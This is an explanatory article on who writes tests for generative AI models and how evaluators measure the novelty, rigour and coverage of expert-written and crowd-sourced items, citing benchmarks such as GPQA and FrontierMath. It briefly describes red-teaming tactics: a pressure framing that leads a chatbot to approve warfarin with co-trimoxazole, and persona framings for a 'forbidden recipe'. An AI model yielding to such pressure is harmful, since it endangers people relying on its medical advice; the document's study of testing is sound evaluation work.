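# Expert-written and crowd-sourced tests for generative AI models

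## Who writes tests for AI models

Generative AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn patterns from existing data and use them to produce new content, such as text, images or audio. Developers, government agencies and outside researchers test these models to find out what they can do and where they go wrong. Some evaluators commission tests from domain experts, who have advanced training or professional experience in the subject of the test. Others collect tests from a crowd, which is open to anyone who answers an open invitation or signs up on a paid task platform, regardless of expertise. Some use both methods.

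The unit of this work is the test item, which combines a question, task or prompt (the input that a model receives) with a way to judge whether the response passes. A multiple-choice question has an answer key, which records the correct option, so a short script can mark thousands of responses. No such key exists for a letter of condolence or a treatment plan, so a grader uses a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria.

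### Estimating ability and searching for failures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised, often quantitative test that compares AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Because every model faces the same items under the same marking, a gap between two scores is some evidence of a gap in ability. In red teaming, people deliberately try to elicit harmful or unwanted behaviour from a model, adapting each prompt to the previous response. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice to military war games and then cybersecurity. If a red team succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, that figure depends on the attackers' skill as much as on the model, and it does not estimate how often ordinary users will encounter the same failure. A benchmark score, even one of 95%, gives no information about failures that the benchmark does not test for.

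NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, used both prewritten prompts and red teaming in a pilot evaluation called ARIA 0.1, along with field testing, in which people use an application much as they might at home. For a meal-planning chatbot, there were eight prewritten prompts, including a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs for a guest with coeliac disease. Red teamers worked without a script and tried to make the chatbot either suggest ingredients that the user cannot eat or withhold recipes that it should give. On a risk scale that runs to 10, where higher is worse, one meal planner scored 6.30 with the prewritten prompts and 3.39 with the red teamers, while a travel planner scored 0.72 and 2.88. An evaluator who used only the prewritten prompts would therefore have found very little wrong with the travel planner. These results cover too few applications and prompts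 to show which method generally gives higher risk scores.

Guidance for evaluators tends to treat automated benchmarks and red teaming separately. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of evaluators, leaves red teaming out of its best-practice document on automated evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that such tests suit organisations short of time, expertise or money, but cannot meet every evaluation objective. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) recommend red teaming by outside human testers when a system is so new that nobody has enough experience with it to know what an ideal benchmark would measure. Their testers found that the speech feature of GPT-4o sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which a benchmark writer would have been unlikely to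 anticipate. Once a tester has found such a behaviour, an evaluator can write a benchmark item for it and run that item on every later version.

### Four jobs

"Writing a test" covers four jobs: writing the items, setting the answers, attacking the model and judging its responses. These jobs require different abilities, and one person does not have to do them all.

In an invented example, a woman who looks after her father types: "Dad takes warfarin and the doctor has just given him co-trimoxazole for a bladder infection. Is that OK?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, co-trimoxazole is an antibiotic, and together they can cause serious bleeding. The daughter is a useful test writer because she doesn't know this, so she asks as relatives do, without mentioning the danger. A pharmacist has to set the answer, and decides that a good response must name the bleeding risk, tell the family to ring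 the prescriber before the first dose, and not advise the father to stop his warfarin on his own. Trying to make the model fail takes a different skill. A student with no medical training, but a lot of practice at pressuring chatbots, adds that the doctor has already checked and that the daughter only wants a yes or no, after which the model answers yes.

A second pharmacist should then judge whether the response is safe, since the one who wrote the rubric may read into a vague answer what she hoped to find. The daughter can judge better than either pharmacist whether a worried relative would understand the advice.

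A cardiologist writing the whole item alone would probably write it differently, perhaps as a question about how co-trimoxazole affects INR, a measure of clotting time. That version would be easier to mark, but a model could answer it correctly and still fail to help the daughter.

In practice, the same people often do more than one of these jobs. In human red teaming, experts or crowdworkers commonly both construct the attacks and evaluate the responses, according to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026). NIST split the two jobs in its pilot. Testers held the conversations, and a separate group of seven annotators marked 508 of them. Judging was hard even with the transcripts. Before calibration, the annotators answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 cases when asked whether an application had broken its rules. Answer keys can also be wrong. EconoTimes'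 *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports errors that Liang Yue and Eric Vance found in MMLU, one of the most widely used tests of general and professional knowledge.

Models now write some tests too. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) describes an automated system that built 16 benchmarks of 200 items each from plain descriptions of what to test. Two people then reviewed 50 items from each benchmark, and reviewers checked all the reference answers with a language model's help. Expertise may matter more for this checking than for writing the items.

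### Experts, crowds and the overlap between them

A test writer can be both an expert and a member of a crowd, since "expert" describes what a person knows and "crowd" describes how the person came to take part. One example is a chemistry professor who answers an open call. Expertise also depends on the subject, so a cardiologist whom an evaluator hires to write questions about childhood epilepsy is a well-informed outsider.

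Red teaming shows how easily the label "expert" can mislead. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 researchers who red-team language models. None had worked with specialists from outside computer science on red teaming, although a few had on other projects, including one who worked with biologists on drug discovery. These researchers know a great deal about attacking models, but most of them are presumably no more qualified than the daughter to judge whether a reply about warfarin is dangerous. So it is always worth asking what somebody is an expert in and which of the four jobs that expertise serves.

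Contributors from the crowd differ mainly in why they turn up.

Crowdworkers take tasks from a platform, follow written instructions and earn money per task or per hour. An evaluator can get thousands of test items from them quickly, but a worker paid per task has an incentive to write the first item that will be accepted.

Volunteers test AI models out of curiosity or concern. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. Volunteers aren't paid to be thorough, and they tend to test whatever interests them.

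Competition entrants work towards a prize, so the rules influence what they submit. In November 2026, Google DeepMind opened a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Such a contest rewards entrants for finding failures rather than for measuring how common they are.

Ordinary users create tests as a by-product of asking their own questions. On the website Chatbot Arena, for example, visitors type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous replies. Their prompts come closest to real use, but they have no answer key.

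Ahmad and colleagues say that commissioned contributors include individual specialists, academic groups and firms that sell red teaming. They also count public arenas with bounties as a source of outside testers.

### From crowdworkers to specialists

Benchmarks influenced AI research long before generative models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that in 1987 a speech benchmark from DARPA, the American defence research agency, showed that the best AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. That result contributed to a loss of funding. In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark of images labelled by crowdworkers, and funding returned.

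Language researchers also used crowdworkers to write tests. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus of 2015, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that had to be true of the scene, one that might be true and one that could not be. A year later, crowdworkers wrote the questions for SQuAD, a reading test whose answers all lie in passages from Wikipedia. Any careful reader could write or check such items. In 2018 the GLUE benchmark combined results on several datasets of this type into a single score. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) recounts that models passed the human level on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, less than eighteen months after its release.

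Researchers responded with broader tests, and then with harder ones. Hundreds of them contributed tasks to the BIG-bench benchmark. For MMLU, the test with the faulty answer keys, students gathered questions from practice exams and other online sources, at levels from elementary school to professional. By then, models were beginning to need questions too hard for most crowdworkers to check. A worker who cannot tell whether an answer about quantum chemistry is right cannot write or grade the question. This led to tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) describes GPQA as 448 science questions written and verified by people who held doctorates or were studying for them. Humanity's Last Exam sought questions of that level through an open call.

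Esposito and Zhang give a simple model of why this happened. They write the power of an item to tell models apart as

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z)$$

where $\theta$ is the item's difficulty, $c$ is the capability of the best current models and $z$, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or models have already seen the item or tuned to it. The function $\phi$ peaks when difficulty equals capability. An item that every model solves has no power to separate them, and neither has one that every model fails. As $c$ rises, then, the useful items are harder and harder ones. The authors add two assumptions: that better evaluators produce more difficult items, and that the cost of an item climbs ever more steeply with its difficulty. Many people can write an easy or middling item, on this account, and very few can write one at the frontier. The first part of the model is close to arithmetic. The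 assumptions about labour are the contestable part, and the data that Esposito and Zhang bring to them come from micro1, a platform that deals in expert labour and so has a stake in its being scarce.

### What each side is expected to add

One hypothesis based on this history is that experts write sounder and harder items, while crowds write more varied ones. Parts of it already look doubtful.

Some of the best evidence for expert-written tests concerns how long a test stays useful. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks for saturation, the point at which leading models score so high and so close together that a test no longer separates them. Nearly half were highly saturated. This was more common among crowdsourced benchmarks than expert-curated ones, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were also older, and age predicts saturation. The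 paper does report lower saturation for expert-curated benchmarks of comparable age. In a statistical model that included all the factors, however, the consistent predictors were age and the number of items, and a crowd can supply more items.

Even the effect of test size needs careful interpretation, because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of items. If a test became sixteen times as long and the models' scores stayed the same, an index of 0.78 ("high") would drop to 0.37 ("moderate"). None of this shows whether the items are sound, since a benchmark full of wrong answer keys could still separate models for years.

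Questions that are hard for people can be easy for models, and the reverse. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 prompts that almost anyone can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to succeed every time, across repeated attempts and four closely related prompts, the average fell to 85.8%. Much of that drop comes from the stricter marking, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, so the result may not carry over to text. Still, writing the mug question took no expert knowledge, and it is quite possible that a crowd would find more questions like it than a panel of professors would.

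Recruiting more testers does not necessarily make the group more diverse. *STAR* (2024) points out that in earlier red-teaming studies, most participants identified as white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and men often outnumbered women. Most of the attacks were in English. Several standard red-teaming benchmarks are also only in English, and people who can red-team in Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin are particularly scarce. Evaluators who want such testers will probably have to seek them out, as they would a subject expert such as a pharmacist.

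## Defining novelty, rigour and coverage before collecting tests

To find out whether experts write sounder test items and crowds write more varied ones, an evaluator has to measure soundness and variety. Novelty is how far an item, or the failure it reveals, differs from what earlier tests and training data contain. Rigour is how well the item's answer, grading and intended meaning hold up under independent checking. Coverage is the share of the relevant tasks, users and types of failure that the whole test samples. Evaluators should choose their measures before collecting any items, because those who choose afterwards can, even unintentionally, pick measures that favour the source they already preferred.

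### What the test is meant to measure

A test can do well on all of these measures and still test the wrong thing. For example, a set of original, carefully checked questions about blood chemistry is a poor way to find out whether a chatbot gives families safe advice about medicines. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure.

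*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of benchmarks for language models. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences to 2,189, a language model reduced those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read the remainder and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded the intended target of measurement, the task used as a proxy for it, the scoring method and the conclusions drawn. With GSM8K, for instance, the target is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and a response scores if its final answer matches the key exactly.

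Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were of concepts with disputed meanings, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. A single reviewer coded most of the papers, and when two people coded the same 46, their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark may also be valid even if its authors never argue that it is. The review leaves out tests that companies publish outside conferences.

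Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark authors: define the phenomenon, measure only that, sample items representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for leaks into training data, use statistics, analyse the errors and justify the benchmark's validity. A benchmark can easily measure something else by accident. About a fifth of the benchmarks reviewed required a structured output format, and a model that knows the answer can still lose the mark by getting the format wrong. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately.

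Once models have been scored, correlations between tests offer a further check on whether the tests measure the intended ability. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate to some degree, and the pattern of correlations should also distinguish that ability from others. This check requires results from many models on several tests, so it cannot replace a clear definition at the start.

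### Novelty

The easiest way to measure novelty is to check for shared wording. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts a test item into overlapping 50-character pieces and looks up each one in a large body of text. It labels the item clean if fewer than 20% of the pieces appear there, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious otherwise.

Developers use similar searches to look for contamination, which is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. The developers of the K2-Horizon models searched for any run of eight words or word fragments that a training document shared with a benchmark item. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports matches in at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data, and says that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

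That gap is large. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for what they call semantic duplicates, which are training examples that differ from a test item in wording but teach a model enough to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in the programming test MBPP and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. They then ran several developers' published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. An item that passes a wording check is therefore unlikely to be a copy, but it may well be a reworded version of an old problem.

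Embeddings get closer to meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), which deals with creative writing, scores the novelty of a text by its distance to the closest reference text. Applied to test items, this becomes

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \min_{r \in R}\left(1 - \frac{e_x \cdot e_r}{\lVert e_x\rVert\,\lVert e_r\rVert}\right)$$

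where $x$ is the new item, $R$ is the collection of existing items, and $e_x$ and $e_r$ are the embeddings of the new item and of one existing item. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A copy therefore has a novelty of 0.

Two items can be close merely because they share a topic. Spiesberger and colleagues found that only 60% to 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates. When they trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test, its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Training it on close neighbours that were not duplicates barely changed its accuracy. An evaluator who rejects every item under some distance will throw away good items on familiar topics and still let some duplicates through. It is better to use the distance to shortlist pairs and then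 have somebody read them.

Embedding distance can also make an item look newer than it is. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026), two embedding-distance measures detected copied and paraphrased papers almost perfectly, but did much worse when the old claims came from several papers, because no single paper closely resembled the new text. A test item that combines two familiar problems could probably be mistaken for a new one for the same reason.

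Other measures compare the new items with each other. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) scores a batch of red-teaming prompts by how few words they have in common. Testers can raise such a score without finding new weaknesses. For example, if a hundred testers ask for the same forbidden recipe on behalf of different people, such as a grandmother, a novelist or a chemistry teacher, their prompts will look varied even though they all exploit the same weakness.

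For stress-testing, the more useful question is whether an item reveals a new type of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to decide. For example, if a chatbot has already approved taking warfarin with co-trimoxazole, a tester might then get it to approve warfarin with ibuprofen, which can also cause bleeding. Under a fixed list of failure types, both cases are missed drug interactions, so the second is not new. A second rule counts a failure as new if existing fixes would not prevent it. If the only fix was a warning about co-trimoxazole, the ibuprofen case is new. A third rule compares the failures' embeddings, and the answer depends on the similarity threshold the evaluator chooses. The second rule is probably the most useful to a developer, but outside evaluators often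 don't know what the developer has fixed.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) instead uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to count how many different features a benchmark activates per item. A benchmark whose items keep activating the same features is likely to be redundant. Across 17 benchmarks, this count correlated at about 0.85 with a more direct measure of redundancy, how few items are needed to rank the models in the same order as the full benchmark. The method needs no scores, but it needs access to a model's internals and cannot show whether any of the features matter to users.

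### Rigour

The simplest check of rigour is to have a second qualified person answer the item without seeing the answer key. If their answer differs from the key, the key may be wrong, the question may be ambiguous, or the second person may not know enough. For open-ended tasks, two graders can mark the same responses independently.

Some agreement will happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

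$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Two pharmacists might each label the same 100 responses, call 90 safe and 10 unsafe, and agree on 84. Random labelling in the same proportions would produce agreement on 82 responses on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is only (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The pharmacists agree that a response is unsafe in only two cases. If each had called half of the responses safe, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. Evaluators should therefore publish the counts along with kappa, because a low value can reflect careless raters, a rare label or both.

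Kappa measures agreement between raters, so a high kappa doesn't show that an answer key is correct. Two relatives with no medical training could have a perfect kappa even if both wrongly accept a chatbot's claim that the antibiotic is fine. Experts who learned from the same outdated textbook can also agree on a mistake. Catching wrong answer keys therefore takes more than a second opinion from someone with a similar background.

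Another check uses the pattern of right and wrong answers. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the skill of each test taker and the properties of each item together. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, use a version with two properties per item:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\beta - \theta)}}$$

A test taker, who may be a person or a model, has skill $\beta$. An item has difficulty $\theta$ and discrimination $\gamma$, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with skill. A test taker whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If $\gamma$ is 2, the chance is 88% for someone whose skill is one unit above the difficulty and 12% for someone one unit below it. If $\gamma$ is 0, everyone has a 50% chance and the item gives no information about skill. *An Interpretable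 and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) recommends removing such items.

Low discrimination is often a sign of a badly written question. Sung and colleagues give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", to which both Atlanta and Tbilisi are correct answers. The success rate alone would not reveal the problem, because about as many people might answer this question correctly as would a hard but clear one. Discrimination can reveal it, because knowing more geography doesn't help anyone guess which Georgia the writer meant.

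However, the estimate depends on which models take the test. When every model fails an item, their results cannot show whether the item is excellent or broken. *MMGist* (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that combine images and text. Every model failed the same 695 items, and human reviewers found defects in 27.8% of these. The models averaged over 90% on nearly half of all the items, so those items did little to separate them. Human reviewers should first check the items that all models fail.

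People's answers can also help to separate the good hard items from the bad ones. Sung and colleagues built a score called AdvScore, which is high when an item is hard for models but not for people:

$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \delta}\,(1 + D)$$

The margin $\mu$ is the chance that a skilled human answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the group's average. The spread $\delta$ measures how much the most skilled humans differ in their chance of answering correctly, and lowers the score of questions that may be ambiguous. $D$ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the question's discrimination. If skilled humans have an 80% chance and skilled models 50%, with $\delta$ = 0.1 and $D$ = 0.9, the score is about 0.52. The score is negative if the models do better than the humans.

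The researchers compared four sets of questions, using 9,347 human responses and ten models. Their own set, AdvQA, scored 0.31, and the older TrickMe scored 0.13. FM2 and Bamboogle, also designed to be hard for models, scored -0.07 and -0.21. The ten models date from 2020 to 2024, so the scores show that such tests go out of date, but they are little evidence of which questions are hard for models now.

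AdvQA also offers limited evidence about who should write test items. In early trials, crowdworkers often wrote ambiguous or badly formed questions, such as one about who led the final siege of Constantinople. The researchers then turned to expert trivia writers, who could see how models responded as they wrote. Only 182 of their 399 questions were kept after editing and feedback from expert players. The paper gives no failure rate for the crowdworkers, so it is better evidence for careful editing than for ranking one group above the other.

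AdvScore also has limitations. Since $\delta$ is an average deviation between probabilities, it cannot exceed 0.5, so even the most divisive question keeps two thirds of its margin. And if the models and nearly all the people who try a sound quantum chemistry question get it wrong, the question will score close to zero. The score suits tests of what people find easy, but evaluators need a different measure for ability at the limits of human knowledge.

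### Coverage

Evaluators can measure coverage with a grid. Pharmacists planning a test of medicine advice might list ten kinds of dangerous mistake, four kinds of user and three languages, which makes 120 cells. If the finished items fall into 90 of those cells, coverage is 75%, and the pharmacists know which items to commission next. One item per cell is weak evidence, though. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies a related idea to sensor data, sets a minimum number of examples for each situation.

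Such planning is fairly common. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 55.2% of benchmarks used at least some targeted sampling, which means defining a space of tasks and deliberately choosing items within it. Only 17.1% drew any items at random, and 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. Convenient data can be skewed in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, the AIME mathematics exam bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a model's score on it does not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

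A coverage grid leaves out any mistake that its designers did not imagine, such as GPT-4o's imitation of the user's voice. A team could fill every cell with tests and still not know how much the grid leaves out.

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet caught, and they solve it by looking at the rare catches. The more species they have caught only once, the more they probably have left to find. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed one of the standard estimates while breaking codes in the Second World War. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied this approach to software testing, treating types of program behaviour as species.

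For AI failures, let $n$ be the number of failures found, $S$ the number of different types among them, $f_1$ the number of types seen exactly once and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next failure will be of a new type, is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

and the Chao1 estimate of the total number of types, seen and unseen, is

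$$S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Suppose that a crowd and a group of experts have tested the same chatbot, with these invented results:

| | Failures ($n$) | Types ($S$) | Seen once ($f_1$) | Seen twice ($f_2$) | Unseen mass | Estimated total types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 400 | 60 | 24 | 12 | 24/400 = 6% | 60 + 576/24 = 84 |
| Experts | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 20/80 = 25% | 40 + 400/20 = 60 |

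Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, relay Good's intuitive argument for the first formula. If one more failure arrives and the order of arrival doesn't matter, this last failure is equally likely to be any of the $n + 1$ now in the collection. It is of a new type only if its type occurs exactly once in that collection, and the chance of that is about $f_1/n$.

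To derive Chao1, suppose that testers find each type an average of $\lambda$ times, with random (Poisson) variation. Then the number of types seen once should be $\lambda$ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice should be $\lambda/2$ times the number seen once. Solving these for the number never seen gives $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. For the crowd that is 24 types, more than a quarter of the estimated total. Because these types are rare, they account for only 6% of the failures that the crowd would find next.

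Some real failures are easier to find than others, so Chao1 is better read as "at least about 84". *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) found that simple estimates like this one tend to be too low when the sample is small and some species are much rarer than others. If no type occurs exactly twice, the formula would divide by zero, so a common substitute for its second term is $f_1(f_1 - 1)/2$.

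The Good-Turing estimate is also uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that holds however common or rare the types are. At 95% confidence, the true value is within about 26 percentage points of the estimate for 400 failures and within about 58 points for 80. These are worst-case limits and the error is usually smaller, but 80 failures are too few for a firm conclusion.

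Both formulas depend heavily on the number of types seen only once, so their results change with how finely someone sorts the failures. Geneticists have the same problem when a misread DNA sequence looks like a new species. Chiu and Chao note that such errors inflate the number of species seen only once, which can make up more than 60% of the species in a sample. Suppose a second reader decides that ten of the experts' one-off types are really five types seen twice each. The unseen mass drops from 25% to 12.5%, and the estimated total drops from 60 types to about 38, with no new tests. The same person should therefore sort both groups' failures, using a rule written in advance and without knowing which group found each failure.

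Even with perfect sorting, each estimate applies only to the process that produced the sample. The crowd's 6% is the chance that the next failure will be of a new type if the same sort of crowd tests the same model with the same instructions and rewards. It doesn't apply to failures that a pharmacist would find. If the crowd and the experts have 15 types in common, they have already found 85 between them. That is more than the crowd's estimated total of 84, because that estimate covers only the types that the crowd could eventually find.

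For the same reason, evaluators should calculate the estimates separately before pooling the failures. *A hundred species, mostly new*, a survey of ribbon worms in Oman, calculated Chao1 separately for hard and soft seabeds because the formula assumes uniform sampling. The estimates also assume that testers work independently. If one member of the crowd posts a successful trick and fifty others copy it, the number of failures rises sharply and the estimated unseen mass falls, even though nobody has explored anything new.

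The estimate also depends on what $n$ counts, which in the example is failures. If the crowd needed 10,000 conversations to find its 400 failures, the chance that the next conversation will reveal a new type is only about 24 in 10,000. This figure is more useful for deciding whether to go on testing, but evaluators who check it daily and stop the first time it looks low enough will tend to stop too soon. Li and colleagues devised an upper limit on this chance that remains valid whenever the tester decides to stop. They tried it on records of real coding sessions and needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new type of failure in the next one was below 10%. Their method can also correct for testers whose tasks differ from those of future users, but only if the evaluator knows how much more or less common each task is, which is usually unknown with an open crowd. The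 method also treats all failures alike, so a rare failure that could kill someone counts the same as a rare spelling mistake.

No formula can correct for failures that testers do not recognise. When the chatbot tells the daughter that her father can take the antibiotic with his warfarin and she does not notice the error, the failure never enters the sample, not even as a type seen once. A thousand more relatives would push the unseen mass closer to zero while the most dangerous failure was still missing from the sample. Li and colleagues therefore require that every true failure, including those the first judge passed, has some chance of reaching a reliable judge.

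In practice, a pharmacist could check a random sample of the conversations in which the crowd noticed nothing wrong, which can save a lot of expert time. In the coding experiment, Li and colleagues also tried a cheap automatic judge with occasional checks, which cut the number of reliable judgements from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. Because the "reliable" judgements came from another language model, the experiment shows the trade-off between judgements and sessions, but not how many failures a human expert would have caught.

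## Commissioning tests from domain experts

Evaluators commission domain experts mainly to catch mistakes that other testers would not recognise, such as a chatbot approving the use of warfarin with co-trimoxazole. But an expert who writes alone can record a wrong answer or leave out a detail that any colleague would take for granted. Careful evaluators therefore have other people try each test item before using it.

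### From a specialty to a finished item

The evaluator first defines the specialty narrowly enough to know whom to hire. For a test of medical advice, "medicine" is too broad, but the specialty might be interactions between drugs that adults take at home, which community pharmacists deal with every day. The specialty must also be broad enough that someone other than the writer can check the answers.

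The next step is recruitment. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI hired professionals to write a test of office work. Candidates needed at least four years in their occupation and a record of promotion or recognition, and they had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The average recruit had 14 years of experience. Experienced professionals don't always write good questions, so it is sensible to pay each candidate for two or three sample items before offering more work.

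The payment rules should reward items that are both sound and hard. In a hypothetical scheme, two other experts and three skilled non-experts try each item. The writer earns $40, plus $30 for each expert who agrees with the answer key and $20 for each non-expert who gets the item wrong. A sound, hard item then earns $160. An item with a wrong key earns $100, because the non-experts get it wrong but the experts disagree with the key. An easy item that everyone gets right also earns $100. If the evaluator paid a bonus only for stumping the non-experts, an item with a wrong key would earn as much as a sound, hard one. The checking experts should get a flat fee, since paying them to agree would encourage them to guess the writer's answer.

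Writers also need a brief that describes what the evaluator will accept. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) asked contributors for physics problems that related to current research, had no answer in print or online, and had a known solution that was easy to verify but hard to guess. It also asked them not to publish their solutions soon. A brief for pharmacists would need to specify who is asking the model, because a patient's worried daughter and a ward nurse need different answers.

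Suppose a pharmacist writes the test question "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" She is thinking of ramipril but forgets to say so. Her answer key says that a good response advises against it, because ibuprofen can weaken the tablets' effect and strain the kidneys. A second pharmacist, who hasn't seen the key, replies that it depends on the tablets, because the concern is serious with ramipril and much smaller with amlodipine.

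She can now name the drug, which makes the item easier to mark. Or she can leave the question vague, as a patient would, and change the key so that a good response includes a question about which tablets the person takes. The vague version is probably the better test of a chatbot for the public. Either way, someone who has not seen the first draft needs to answer the revised item without seeing the key. Blind answers are worth the extra money because a checker who reads the key first may well find it reasonable and overlook the missing detail.

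Skilled non-experts try the item last, because a revision can accidentally give away the answer. They might be biochemists or engineers with a search engine and half an hour. If most of them succeed, the item may test little more than the ability to search, which is a reason to drop it from a test of specialist reasoning. It can still be useful in a test of safe advice, because a model that gets it wrong can hurt someone.

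### GPQA

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, is the best-known test to use both checks. Its 448 science questions each have four options, and the writers tried to make them "Google-proof", meaning that a clever outsider could not find the answer by searching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who held or were studying for a doctorate in the subject chose the right option 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting errors they recognised in hindsight, and that skilled non-experts did so 34% of the time, after spending more than half an hour per question on average with unrestricted web access.

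Blind guessing alone would give 25%. If people either know the answer or guess at random, and $k$ is the share of questions they know, their accuracy $a$ is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{4a-1}{3}$$

The value of $k$ is 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts. So the non-experts found the answer to about one question in eight by searching for half an hour. The true shares are probably lower, because people can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer.

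The experts' result is less reassuring than the non-experts', because even by the more generous figure, about a quarter of the experts' answers did not match the key. Some of those keys may be wrong. In other cases the expert may have worked in a different branch of the subject, since a doctorate in chemistry doesn't cover all of chemistry.

GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 GPQA questions that both checking experts answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly. Requiring both experts to be right is the stricter condition, since two people who guess at random will both be right only 6% of the time, whereas most of a group of three random guessers will be wrong 84% of the time. Because of this selection, the checking experts score 100% on Diamond, so an evaluator who wants to compare models with people has to recruit new experts. The filter may also have removed some excellent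 questions that were too hard for one of the two checkers. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA appeared.

### Difficulty and realism in later tests

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but unlike most professional work, and later tests have tried to be both harder and more realistic.

FrontierMath is difficult because its mathematics problems are new. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built it with more than 70 mathematicians and funding from OpenAI. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), the problems require several steps of reasoning and resist brute force and shortcuts. The answers must also be "guessproof", which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes as a guard against guesswork. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes several hundred unpublished problems, which range from undergraduate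 level in the lowest tier to research level in Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote the 50 Tier 4 problems as short research projects, and Epoch AI thought that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

The problems did not stay hard for long. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports a blind trial in which Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers, so the system's developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems that were not public samples. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4. The mathematicians could evidently write problems that were hard for other mathematicians, but they could not predict how long those problems would stay hard for models.

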